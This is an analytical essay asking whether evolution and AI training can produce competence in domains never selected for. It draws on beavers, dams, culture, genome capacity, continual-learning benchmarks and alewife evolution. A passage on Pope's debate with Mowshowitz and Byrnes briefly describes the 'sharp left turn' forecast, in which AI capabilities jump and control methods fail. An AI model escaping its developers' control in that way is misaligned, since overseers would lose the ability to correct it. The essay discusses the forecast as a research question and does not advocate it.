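
1. Natural selection fitted beavers to building dams.
2. It did not fit humans to building dams or rockets.
3. Humans excel at building both.
4. Therefore a process that selects for success at some tasks can produce competence at others.
5. Training an AI model is such a process.
6. Therefore training can produce a model that is competent at tasks it was never trained on.

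The fifth step depends first on whether the fourth step's conclusion about selection is correct. It also depends on whether training resembles natural selection closely enough, which is a separate question.

That conclusion follows whether or not any other animal builds dams, provided that selection never prepared humans to build them and humans build them well. Beavers are still a useful contrast, because they show what direct selection for a skill looks like. They are also slightly awkward for the argument, since selection produced them too and they stayed within the domain that shaped them.

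### What beavers inherit and what they learn

A beaver dam is a wall of felled trees, branches, stones and mud across a stream. The water that collects behind it covers the entrance to the beavers' lodge and keeps predators out. The beavers' tools are part of their bodies. Their teeth contain iron and work like chisels, as the writer Ben Goldfarb explains on Radiolab (2025).

In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers by hand, away from adults, to find out how much of their dam-building is inborn. Given running water and suitable material, they built dams without ever having seen one, using much the same movements as wild beavers. He also found that the sound of running water helps to trigger building. Beavers would pile material near a loudspeaker playing the sound, even though there was no leak to stop.

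The same line of research suggests that this behaviour is more complicated than the blind reflex it resembles. Beavers took a long time to respond to the loudspeaker. Wilsson and the French biologist P. B. Richard also found that beavers eventually plugged a pipe that carried water through their dam, even when its opening was several metres upstream and the water entered it silently. They must have been responding to something other than sound, perhaps the falling water level or the current at the pipe.

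Beavers also learn from experience. The young usually stay with their parents for about two years, so they can watch and help with repairs, and practice probably makes them better at choosing sites and materials. Wilsson's animals show only that the basic skill doesn't depend on teaching. But what beavers learn seems to stay close to what they inherited. They adjust dams to new streams but haven't developed new kinds of engineering, such as irrigation.

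So selection did fit beavers to dams, and biologists have gone further. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that a beaver's phenotype, the set of observable traits that its genes help to produce, includes its dam as well as traits such as the shape of its teeth. If a genetic variant leads beavers to pack mud more tightly, and their ponds then hold more water and more of their young survive, the variant becomes more common. Selection has then acted on the gene through the dam, just as it acts on other genes through teeth. *The Definitive "Are Beavers Born With The Innate Disposition To Build Dams..."* (Cassius, 2024), an internet forum discussion, quotes a summary in which Dawkins distinguishes three forms of extended phenotype. One is animal architecture, such as beaver dams and the portable cases that caddisfly larvae make.

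Dams also change how natural selection acts on the beavers that live behind them. In a deep, permanent pond, a beaver that swims well or stores food under water has an advantage it would not have in a shallow stream. Later generations inherit the pond as well as their parents' genes. Biologists call this niche construction, a term that John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman did much to establish.

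Niche construction complicates the human half of the argument, because people have also long lived in conditions they made themselves. The standard example is dairy farming. In populations that kept cattle for milk, selection favoured adults who could digest it. Our ancestors had also been making stone tools for more than two million years, long enough for toolmaking to affect which hands and brains selection favoured. Selection therefore prepared humans for technology to some extent.

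### How unprepared were humans?

The narrower claim, that selection didn't fit humans to dams and rockets in particular, still holds. The oldest dams that archaeologists have found date from about 5,000 years ago, or 200 generations at 25 years each, and most people's ancestors in that time had no part in building them. The case is even stronger for rockets, because only 66 years passed between the Wright brothers' first powered flight and the first Moon landing, and no set of genes for spaceflight could have spread through a population in under three generations. Unlike Wilsson's young beavers, children who grow up without seeing a dam don't start building them in a set way when they hear running water.

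A large dam also demands much more than an intuition for piling up stones. Water pressure rises with depth, so the total push on each metre of a dam's width is

F = ½ρgh²

where ρ is the density of water, g is the strength of gravity and h is the depth of the water. At a depth of 2 metres the push equals the weight of about 2 tonnes. At 200 metres it is about 20,000 tonnes, which is 10,000 times as much for 100 times the depth. Someone who had only ever dammed brooks, and who scaled up the wall in proportion to the water, would be badly wrong. Engineers deal with this by calculating, and nobody is born knowing the formula.

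But selection did give humans most of what they use to learn such a formula and act on it. Shapira, while arguing for something else, points out that people don't have to work out that the world contains solid three-dimensional objects, because the brain comes with that "firmware" and other animals share it. People also inherit skilful hands, a capacity for language and a strong tendency to copy one another. Building a simple dam of stones and mud combines these abilities in a new way. An engineer designing a large dam also needs mathematics, which is further from anything our ancestors did, though it involves counting, drawing and following an argument.

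The LessWrong entry explains human generality by the subproblems that different tasks share. In its example, captaining a ship, working as a smith and fighting with a spear may all require breaking a long plan into stages and correcting movements as they go wrong. An ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain thinks the three have nothing in common. If the human brain handles the shared subproblems better than a chimpanzee's does, people will be better at all three jobs, and at others that don't exist yet. The entry calls this example hugely oversimplified and says nobody knows how many new or improved abilities separate the human brain from earlier primate brains.

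This is the most plausible account of how the argument's conclusion could be true, but it also limits what the conclusion means. Competence spreads from one task to another to the extent that both depend on the same underlying abilities. LessWrong gives examples at both extremes. Anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, but engineers built programs that play Go better than any human without giving them general intelligence. Dams and spears evidently share enough for a human brain to generalise from one to the other, but that doesn't show which tasks share enough for a different kind of learner.

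### How good are humans at it?

Humans are good at building dams. The U.S. Department of Energy counts more than 80,000 human-built dams in the United States, including the Hoover Dam, which is over 220 metres high. The longest known beaver dam, in Wood Buffalo National Park in Canada, is more than 700 metres long, compared with about 380 metres for the top of the Hoover Dam. But people have built much longer dams elsewhere, and some human-built dams also generate electricity.

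The examples make humans look more general than they are, because people chose them in hindsight. Yudkowsky himself denies that humans are fully general, and gives coding as a weak spot in remarks that *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* discusses. The LessWrong entry attributes our bad programming partly to brains adapted to the savanna. Medicine is a more worrying example. Doctors had the same kind of brain as the people who built aqueducts, yet they bled their patients for some two thousand years and mostly harmed them. It is much harder to learn from the result of a treatment than from the visible failure of a dam, because a patient may recover or die for many reasons.

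The argument needs only one success, so this selective choice of examples doesn't weaken it, but it would matter a great deal for estimating how often a general learner succeeds in a domain new to it.

The comparison also depends on whether "humans" means individuals or societies. One person without tools or schooling might build a worse dam than a young beaver. The Hoover Dam needed thousands of workers, industries to supply cement and steel, and a body of engineering knowledge that none of the workers had discovered alone.

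### The objection from culture

The best objection to the argument is that human engineers had data on dams, even though natural selection hadn't trained them to build any. They had seen rivers and earlier dams, and other people had taught them.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our species owes its success mainly to culture, meaning skills and knowledge that people copy from one another and improve over many generations, and much less to the problem-solving ability of individuals. Some of his evidence comes from explorers who were stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. They copied the Aboriginal practice of eating nardoo, a fern, but apparently not the full method of preparing it, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They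 ate plenty of it but wasted away and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

Burke and Wills had human brains, a strong motive and several weeks to experiment, and the domain was only another part of the Earth. If general intelligence were enough, they should have managed. But they lacked a procedure that other people had worked out and passed on, probably without knowing why it was necessary.

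Even the Moon landing drew on earlier experiments and experience, although no human ancestor had to cope with a vacuum. Scientists had been making vacuums in laboratories since the seventeenth century, and NASA tested its spacesuits in vacuum chambers. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Saturn V rocket, had built the V-2 for Germany during the Second World War. Some scientists had feared that a spacecraft would sink into deep dust on the Moon, so NASA sent robots first, and Surveyor 1 landed safely in 1966. NASA therefore had a good deal of data about the ground before Neil Armstrong walked on it.

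The objection also affects Yudkowsky's measure of intelligence, which divides what a system achieves by the earlier optimisation that went into it. If the beaver's total includes millions of years of selection for dam building, the engineer's should presumably include the several thousand years in which other people built dams and saw some of them fail. The engineer probably still scores higher, because thousands of years is much less than millions and the same education also helps with building bridges. But the gap is smaller than it appears in the story of the human who watches for a moment and understands.

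### Who taught the first dam builder?

Defenders of the argument can reply that people had to create the culture that later engineers learned from. Someone built the first dam without being taught how. A model's training text comes from outside the model, but no earlier species left humanity any texts on engineering. Every piece of engineering knowledge began as something a person noticed or tried, and each of those people had a brain that selection had shaped for other purposes.

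The first dam builders had some examples to learn from. Landslides and fallen trees block streams, and in some regions people could have watched beavers. Early builders also made mistakes. About 2600 BC, Egyptian workers began a large stone-faced dam, now called Sadd el-Kafara, in a dry valley south of Cairo. It seems to have had no channel to carry off excess water, and a flood destroyed it before they had finished. The reply therefore shows that people could collect evidence for themselves and that later builders could learn from earlier failures, not that anyone mastered dams without evidence.

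The second part of the reply concerns the ability to learn from others. Selection may have favoured people who were good at copying how to make a spear or prepare a root, and the same ability then let their descendants learn algebra and rocketry. If Henrich is right, selection made humans very good at learning from others rather than at solving problems alone, but that talent still extends to subjects that played no part in forming it. A chimpanzee given the same textbooks as an engineering student would learn very little from them.

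Both sides can be right, because they are describing different learners. An individual engineer had already learned about dams from lectures and site visits, so they were never an unseen domain. They were new to the human species, which mastered them over several thousand years through its own trial and error. The dam argument therefore supports the conclusion that selection can produce learners who come to master things it never selected for. It does not show that such learners can do well in a new domain at once, because the history of engineering contains hardly any examples of that.

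### One species among millions

If all of this is granted, humans are one example of a learner that became competent outside the tasks that shaped it. One example is enough to refute the claim that no learner ever can. Casado could accept this, since he thinks that people can do something that current models can't.

Human engineering gives very little evidence of how likely such generalisation is. Natural selection has produced millions of species, and only one of them builds rockets. If each of a million lineages had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a rocket builder, we would expect about a thousand such species. This calculation is too simple, because related species share most of their history and the first species to develop technology may leave little room for a second. Even so, specialists like bees and beavers are far more common than species that can engineer as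 humans do.

We can't infer from our own existence that a species able to do science was likely to arise. Only such a species will ever ask how likely it was, so whoever asks will find that their own species succeeded, whether the chance was one in ten or one in a billion.

The rarity of general learners among animals isn't strong evidence that AI can't generalise to domains it never saw. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and for most animals a large brain that can learn almost anything isn't worth the food it needs. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A beaver with a reliable inborn way of building dams may have nothing to gain from understanding hydraulics. But developers who want a general learner can choose tasks that reward generality and pay for the electricity.

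## What evolution corresponds to in the training of an AI

The dam argument relies on the assumption that training an AI model resembles the process that produced human engineers. Natural selection and gradient descent both build up small changes that improve some result, and neither needs anyone to understand the product. But an engineer is the product of both natural selection, which shaped her genes over millions of years, and the learning her brain did over a few decades. An AI model is also produced in two stages. Developers choose an architecture (the arrangement of its computations, such as the transformer) and a learning rule, and training then sets the weights. The implications of human history for AI depend on how these two stages correspond to evolution and learning within a lifetime.

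### Two mappings

In the weights mapping, the genome corresponds to a model's trained weights and the ancestral environment to its training data. In the design mapping, the genome corresponds to the architecture and learning rule, and a human lifetime to the training run.

| In humans | Weights mapping | Design mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Developers' search for better designs |
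| Genome | Trained weights | Architecture and learning rule |
| Ancestral environment | Training data | Tasks on which developers compare designs |
| A lifetime of learning | Whatever the model learns in use | The training run |
| A newborn | A newly trained model | An untrained model |

Under the weights mapping, a newly trained model in a new domain corresponds to a newborn. Newborns can't build dams, so human history gives no reason to expect the model to succeed at once. It does suggest that the model could master the domain by learning in use, if that learning is anywhere near as powerful as a brain's learning over twenty years.

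Under the design mapping, the same model is like an adult whose education left the domain out. An engineer's training data included lectures on dams, so her success is not an example of a learner going beyond its data. The dam argument then supports only the claim that a design people picked for some tasks can learn others if someone trains it on them, which hardly anyone disputes. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly for translation, and engineers have since trained transformers on images, proteins and chess. A model with fixed weights also has a disadvantage compared with an adult, who never entirely stops learning.

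Beavers fit the weights mapping quite well. A hand-reared beaver that builds a dam uses a skill it largely inherited, much as a new model uses skills already in its weights. Human engineering seems to fit the design mapping better, since people inherit the ability to learn and then learn engineering from others.

### How much each process can store

The small size of the human genome is a good reason to prefer the design mapping. The genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it holds two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or the 750 megabytes given in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (If Anyone Builds It). A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, more than 16,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome is too small to store the strength of each connection, so it has to encode a plan for growing a brain and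 rules by which the brain learns. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight of a model directly.

If Anyone Builds It also claims that selection could store only a handful of bits per generation in our ancestors, and a calculation supports this. Suppose each couple has eight children, two of whom have children of their own. Selection picks out a quarter of the children, which conveys log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly 6 million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. At 2 bits per generation, selection could have added about 60 kilobytes since then, about the size of a 10,000-word document.

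But "a handful" is too low as a general limit. In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay analysed an idealised population under strong selection. With mutation alone, the population gained about one bit per generation. When parents' genes mixed, so that a child could inherit good variants from both, it could gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. If 100 million bits of the genome affect survival, that is about 10,000 bits per generation. Real populations probably do much worse, because genes interact and many deaths are due to chance.

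If Anyone Builds It infers that a thousand batches of text can teach a model much more than selection adds to genes in a thousand generations, because gradient descent corrects every weight after each batch. But the number of weights that change is a poor measure of how much a model learns. A better limit is how much of the batch the model failed to predict. If a batch has a million tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 0.5, the surprise is one bit per token, or a million bits in total. Much of that is noise, such as a writer's choice between two synonyms. If the weights kept one bit in a thousand, they would gain 1,000 bits per batch, which is far more than 2 but less than MacKay's idealised 10,000. The claim about speed is therefore plausible but not certain.

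The difference in total capacity is much clearer. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over 1,000 times the size of the genome. Even if only a tenth of that space held anything useful, that tenth would be about 100 times the size of the genome.

This matters because a tight limit on storage favours compact, general solutions. If Anyone Builds It uses the example of friendship. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, but the genome had no room for a complete guide to faking it, so selection often produced people who really were friendly, which was simpler. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns in a model. By the same reasoning, selection may have produced a general learner partly because the genome couldn't store thousands of separate skills, and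 a model under less pressure might store the skills instead. Models are still under some pressure, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is over 70 times the size of the weights.

The site's "wild guess" is that language models of 2024 were enormous collections of relatively shallow patterns. Its supporting arithmetic is right. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four steps in each, so it takes roughly 500 consecutive steps to produce a token. The site compares the resulting ability to plan with that of a beaver building a dam. But a model that writes out its reasoning gets about 500 more steps with each token, and can use what it has already written. The models of 2025 were harder to call shallow, as the site acknowledges.

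### What each process rewards

Selection favours animals whose descendants survive, so it provides a single, very late piece of feedback on a whole life, whereas pre-training corrects the model on every token. Selection made up for this slow feedback by giving animals more immediate rewards, such as sweet tastes and relief from pain. Brains learn from these rewards and from their own prediction errors. In the design mapping, these signals correspond to the loss and the scores that developers choose.

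Selection can also change the learner itself. It compares different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent tunes the numbers in a fixed architecture, and If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks as a result. But gradient descent has found at least one way of learning that nobody programmed, in-context learning, which emerged when developers trained language models to predict text. A trained model therefore contains a learner that training produced, as the weights mapping requires.

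The amount of data also counts against a strict design mapping. A child may hear around 100 million words by the early teens, and Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because children also learn by seeing and touching things. But children start with abilities shaped by natural selection, while a model starts from random weights and has to learn everything from its data. Pre-training seems to correspond partly to selection and partly to learning within a lifetime, which makes both mappings too simple.

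### Pope's argument from culture

Pope defends the part of the design mapping that matches a lifetime with a training run. He was answering a forecast known as the "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become capable in many domains at once and methods of keeping them under control fail. The AI researcher Nate Soares, who made this forecast, cites human evolution as a precedent. In a 2023 essay Pope replied that the human jump had a special cause. His argument runs as follows:

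1. Brains learn much faster than genomes change. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genome once.
2. In most species, nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies, and its young start again from the genome.
3. Human culture saves some of it. If one part in 10,000 survives, each generation passes on the equivalent of 120,000 updates, so culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.
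4. The sudden human advance therefore came from keeping what had previously gone to waste. Brains had been improving gradually all along.
5. AI developers don't waste learning in this way. They put most of their computing power into one long training run, rather than into millions of short-lived learners that they then delete.
6. The human jump is therefore no evidence that AI will make a similar one.

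The figure of 100,000 assumes that one update in a brain is worth as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but nobody knows how to compare them. Even if a brain update were worth only a hundredth as much, culture would still be 1,000 times as fast. Some other animals also pass on learned behaviour, as beavers may when their young help with repairs. A commenter on the essay raised this objection and suggested that the test should be whether each generation passes on more than the last did, as human generations do.

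Pope attributes the breadth of human ability to people widening their own "training data", above all through science. He does not think evolution gives us reason to expect a jump in generality without more data. But people had to produce those data themselves, as the first dam builders did. If a model can also produce its own data, then on Pope's account it could enter new domains as humans did.

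The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that explaining an event doesn't make it worthless as evidence. If civilisation had instead progressed slowly and steadily over millions of years, everyone would surely have counted that as a reason to expect slow progress from AI, so the sudden human advance must be some evidence against it. He also thinks that AI systems that help with AI research, or look for their own training data, would be doing much the same thing as humans did through culture. If human generality came from accumulating culture, he says, AI may well become more general in the same way.

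Pope replied in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning systems produces sudden jumps in ability, and let J be the jump that humans made. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | J) / P(not G | J) = [P(J | G) / P(J | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)]

Pope thinks culture would have produced the human jump even without G. If so, both probabilities in the first bracket are close to 1, and the odds on G stay the same. But this holds only if he is almost certain of his explanation. Someone who gave culture alone an 80% chance of producing the jump would put the bracket at 1/0.8 = 1.25, which slightly raises the odds on G. Evolution therefore provides some evidence for G, as Mowshowitz says, but it can't provide much if culture explains most of the jump, as Pope says.

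Pope also rejects a common defence of the analogy, which compares evolution to programmers rather than to gradient descent. He says the reasons programmers choose a learning rule are nothing like the reasons selection favoured one. The same objection applies to the half of the design mapping that matches selection with the developers' search for designs. We can make that match, but we can't use it to predict how one will turn out from the other.

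### Byrnes on generation, selection and accumulation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, also prefers the design mapping. He compares the genome to the program code for an AI that learns to play Pac-Man, and childhood to its training. But he thinks Pope left out most of what makes human learning powerful. On his account, writing in early 2025, progress has three ingredients:

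- generation, which means producing and spreading new ideas
- selection, which means keeping the ideas that work or make sense
- open-ended accumulation, which means building further ideas on the ones that people kept

Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. DeepMind's AlphaZero similarly improved at chess by playing against itself, but it could use the rules of chess to determine who had won. In mathematics, software can similarly check a model's formal proofs. Human mathematicians built their subject without such software, because they could often judge whether an idea was coherent, and they got better at judging this. Byrnes calls this ability discernment and thinks it works in any domain, including those without an automatic check.

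He grants that language models produce ideas and can often judge whether one is plausible. He thinks they lacked a way for good judgements to build up. A person who notices that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out. A model can correct itself within a conversation, but its weights don't change. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without an outside intelligence giving them better brains or new data. Language models have improved because human developers kept supplying both.

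Pope thinks this kind of learning only requires a system to be better at recognising good work than at producing it. The system can then make many attempts, pick the best and train on those, until it reaches the limit of its judgement. Mowshowitz thinks this difference in ability matters less than whether the system can tell useful results from useless ones at all. Byrnes replies that people's judgement improves with practice, which raises the limit.

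Byrnes's three ingredients are a more useful test for a new domain than either mapping. Whatever we compare with its genome, a system has what human engineers had if it can propose ideas about an unfamiliar place, find out which are right and keep those.

### What plays the part of a lifetime

If Anyone Builds It compares the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their past but can't form new lasting memories. Developers now have several ways around this. A model can use material in its prompt, it can keep notes from one session to the next, or developers can train it further. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of learning at work, describes all of these with one formula:

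(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system keeps outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, e for its latest experience, and U for the update method. In-context learning and writing notes change only s, while further training changes θ. A human apprentice can write notes too, but the work also changes the apprentice's brain.

Pope and Byrnes both doubt that changing s is enough. Pope expects prompts to work best in situations like those in the training data, whereas further training can change a model in more ways. Byrnes points out that nobody could gain a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch in ten minutes, whatever they were shown, because understanding has to build up.

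The simplest test is to give a model new knowledge and see whether it can apply it. *CL-bench* (2026) does this with 1,899 tasks, each of which comes with material the model needs and did not learn in pre-training. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Apprentices often have to work out unwritten rules on the job, which is harder than applying knowledge they are given.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six domains, including disease forecasting, poker and radio signal monitoring. In one task, a system had to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with at most 15 exploratory searches for each. The column names were obscure, and prices were in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that worked this out early could answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through,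 the tables and columns changed, so some of what the system had learned was no longer true.

To separate learning from existing skill, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.4 without experience and 0.5 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, had an average gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes, and more elaborate memory systems did no better than the plain history. Some systems kept using mistaken early conclusions after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In a task involving medical studies, no system learned much, although experts had judged the pattern learnable.

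Teaching seems to help models more than experience alone. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent based on Mistral Large, with its weights fixed. The agent solved 6.4% of tasks without memory, 10.3% when it learned from its own experience and about 17% when it received instruction. Among 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory, it succeeded on 22 with instruction and only 5 with experience. But it kept 88% of its earlier solutions when it learned from experience and 65% with instruction, although this difference is very uncertain and could be as small as 2 percentage points. The agent resembles people in one way, since most people also learn engineering faster from a teacher than from their own experience.

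*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to an apprenticeship. It has 120 jobs in 89 professional roles, and each job has five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an engineer who looks after an old processor design has to compare it with the newest version, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a repair, prepare the design for a security review and write a notice for customers about the remaining faults. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the system could carry notes and procedures from job to job.

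These scores are hard to interpret. A system passes an assignment only if it meets every criterion, and assignments have about 27 criteria on average. If it met each one independently 97% of the time, it would pass only 0.97²⁷, or about 44%, of the assignments it attempted. Once it fails an assignment, the rest of the job counts as failed too. A very skilled system could also pass many assignments without learning anything from earlier ones. Giving systems feedback and one chance to revise after a failed attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. This shows that systems can make some use of feedback, but correcting an assignment is easier than applying what was learned to later ones.

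Further training is closer to what a brain does, but it has long had the problem that new lessons can overwrite earlier ones. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a possible remedy that they call sleep. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model first holds new information in short-term components. It then stops taking input while the method moves that information into unused weights, and trains on examples it generates itself. In one experiment, a model learned to translate into a series of languages it had never seen and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary further training and in-context learning led to forgetting. The method is still research, not a product, and people still set the rules for the updates.

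Facts are easier to add than skills, but models don't always retain them. Researchers at Georgia Tech trained models on invented elections, sports results and disasters dated between 2030 and 2035, which no real training data could contain. Inc. Russia reports that with their method, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. For exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, a database lookup still worked better.

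These percentages don't measure how an apprentice would do on the same tests, and a beginner might fail many of the professional assignments that Opus 5 passed. Models begin with far more knowledge than any apprentice, but they are worse at retaining and updating what they learn afterwards. A person who discovers how a database stores prices rarely has to rediscover it, and usually notices when the system changes. *Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes agents that follow fixed rules for what to remember, agents that decide for themselves what to remember within a familiar kind of task, and agents that adapt their way of learning to unfamiliar domains. It places current products such as Codex in the first group, with early signs of the second. People who change trades routinely adapt to an unfamiliar domain.

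## Whether natural selection prepares animals for conditions they never met

People who change trades do so by learning, which leaves open whether genes alone, shaped under one set of conditions, can suit an animal to another. If they can, natural selection can produce competence in conditions it never acted under, even without brains or culture. The comparison with AI training would then no longer depend on humans, a single unusual species.

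A species may do well in a new place because its existing traits happen to work there. Zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, and spread so fast that they clogged water pipes. A trait may also take on a new use, which the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba named exaptation in 1982. Dinosaurs that couldn't fly had feathers, probably for warmth or display, before some of their descendants flew with them. A species may also do badly at first and improve over generations, because selection continues in the new conditions. Of these examples, only the mussels resemble a model that works in a new domain at once with fixed weights. Exaptation usually needs further selection too, since a feather that keeps an animal warm needs considerable reshaping before it is useful for flight.

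Zebra mussels crossed an ocean to reach the Great Lakes, but most of the conditions that matter to them stayed the same. They filter plankton from the water and attach themselves to hard surfaces, and the lakes have plenty of both. An intake pipe is a hard surface with a constant supply of food flowing past. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) treats the mussels as a remarkable case of out-of-distribution success, but these similarities may make it less remarkable than it looks.

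### Streetlights and dams

Hatchling sea turtles dig themselves out of the sand, usually at night, and crawl away from tall dark shapes and towards the brightest part of the low horizon. On a natural beach, the dark shapes are dunes and plants, and the brightest part is the sky over the sea. But the brightest part may be a car park if there are hotels behind the beach, and many hatchlings crawl inland and die of exhaustion or are run over.

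Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. The animal responds to a cue that used to lead to a good result, but people have changed what the cue leads to. For a model, the equivalent is that the rule linking the input to the correct answer has changed, and nothing in the input reveals the change. Mayflies fall into a similar trap. They find water by the polarised light its surface reflects, but dry asphalt can polarise light more strongly, so some mayflies lay their eggs on roads.

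Natural selection can eventually weaken a behaviour that new conditions have made harmful. In 2016 the biologists Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert reported an experiment with ermine moths that they had raised from caterpillars. Some came from dark countryside and others from places that had been artificially lit for decades. The moths from lit places flew to a lamp markedly less often. All of them had grown up in the same conditions, so the difference was probably inherited. Selection had apparently begun to weaken the moths' attraction to light, but only after many had died because of it.

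Alewives are a well-documented case of such change after contact with a new condition, in this case a dam. These small relatives of the herring live along the east coast of North America. Migratory alewives swim up rivers in spring to spawn in lakes, and their young leave for the sea in late summer or autumn. Colonial-era dams in Connecticut permanently trapped some of them in lakes. The dams at Rogers Lake date from the late 1600s, according to Northeast Wildlife Diversity (2017).

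Landlocked alewives now mature earlier than migratory ones, stay smaller as adults and produce fewer eggs (*Independent evolutionary origins of landlocked alewife populations and rapid parallel evolution*, 2008). They also have narrower mouths and smaller gaps between their gill rakers, the comb-like structures that strain food from the water. Velotta, McCormick and Schultz (2014) found that landlocked alewives tolerate fresh water better than migratory ones.

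The fish probably caused some of these changes. Migratory alewives leave each year, and large zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) are common again by spring. Landlocked alewives eat them all year, so only small ones remain, and finer gill rakers help to catch these. *Restoration‐mediated secondary contact leads to introgression of alewife ecotypes* attributes the changes in feeding traits to this feedback. A poor diet can also stunt a fish, so a smaller body doesn't by itself prove that genes have changed.

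*Eco-evolution in size-structured ecosystems* estimates that the change in body form took 45 to 300 years, or 15 to 100 generations if a generation lasts about three years. In the Great Lakes, which alewives reached about 150 years ago, the change reversed. *A century of intermittent eco‐evolutionary feedbacks resulted in novel trait combinations* covers 95 years in which the gaps between the rakers first narrowed, as the fish used up the large zooplankton, and then widened after larger foreign species arrived. Selection seems to have followed present conditions, with no sign that it had anticipated them.

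But selection could act on the trapped alewives only if the first of them survived and bred. They could do so because their young already spent months of every year in lakes. The Atlantic salmon of the Connecticut River, however, soon disappeared from the river after a dam built at Turners Falls in 1798 cut them off from their spawning streams.

### Circuits with a varied past

Some lineages might adapt faster than others because of what their ancestors lived through. This is hard to test in lakes, but Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested it with simulated evolution. Their "organisms" were small logic circuits of up to 12 gates, and a string of 104 bits served as each circuit's genome. A circuit took four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its fitness was the share of the 16 possible input settings for which it gave the right output. One goal was

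(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ, and OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. In each generation the fitter circuits left more copies, with random mutations. Some populations of 5,000 circuits evolved towards this goal for 100,000 generations. For others the goal changed every 20 generations, but always by swapping one part for another. For example, EQ, which gives 1 if its inputs are the same, might replace the first XOR. That swap reverses the right answer for 8 of the 16 settings.

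After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often adapt to a switch within one generation, usually with only one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved towards a fixed goal needed about 12 times as many generations when the goal changed. The difference came from a few positions in the genome where one mutation turned a whole working part into another.

So far this shows only memory, because the same goals kept coming back. To test generalisation, Parter and colleagues chose goals new to both populations and had the two compete, starting from equal numbers. By chance, each would win half the runs. When the new goal combined familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, the circuits that had evolved under changing goals took over in about 75% of runs. When one of the parts was new, such as an AND where there had always been an XOR or EQ, they took over in about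 70%. With random goals they had no advantage.

Simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold into target shapes, gave weaker results. Molecules whose past targets had varied won about 68% of contests when the new shape combined familiar parts in a new way, but they did no better than the others when it included an unfamiliar part.

Every goal in the circuits' past had the form f(g(x, y), h(w, z)), in which one part handles x and y, another handles w and z, and a third combines the results. There are 16 possible functions of two inputs, so at most 16³ = 4,096 goals have this form, out of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible goals. Evolving under varied goals of this form gave the circuits an inductive bias towards this small group, which helped with new goals inside the group but not with random ones. Even inside the group, the bias only made them adapt faster, and they still had to evolve after the goal changed,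 as the alewives did.

The circuits' readiness also declined within a few tens of generations when the goal stopped changing and selection slightly favoured smaller circuits. Readiness required extra gates, which were of no use under a constant goal.

### When selection memorises

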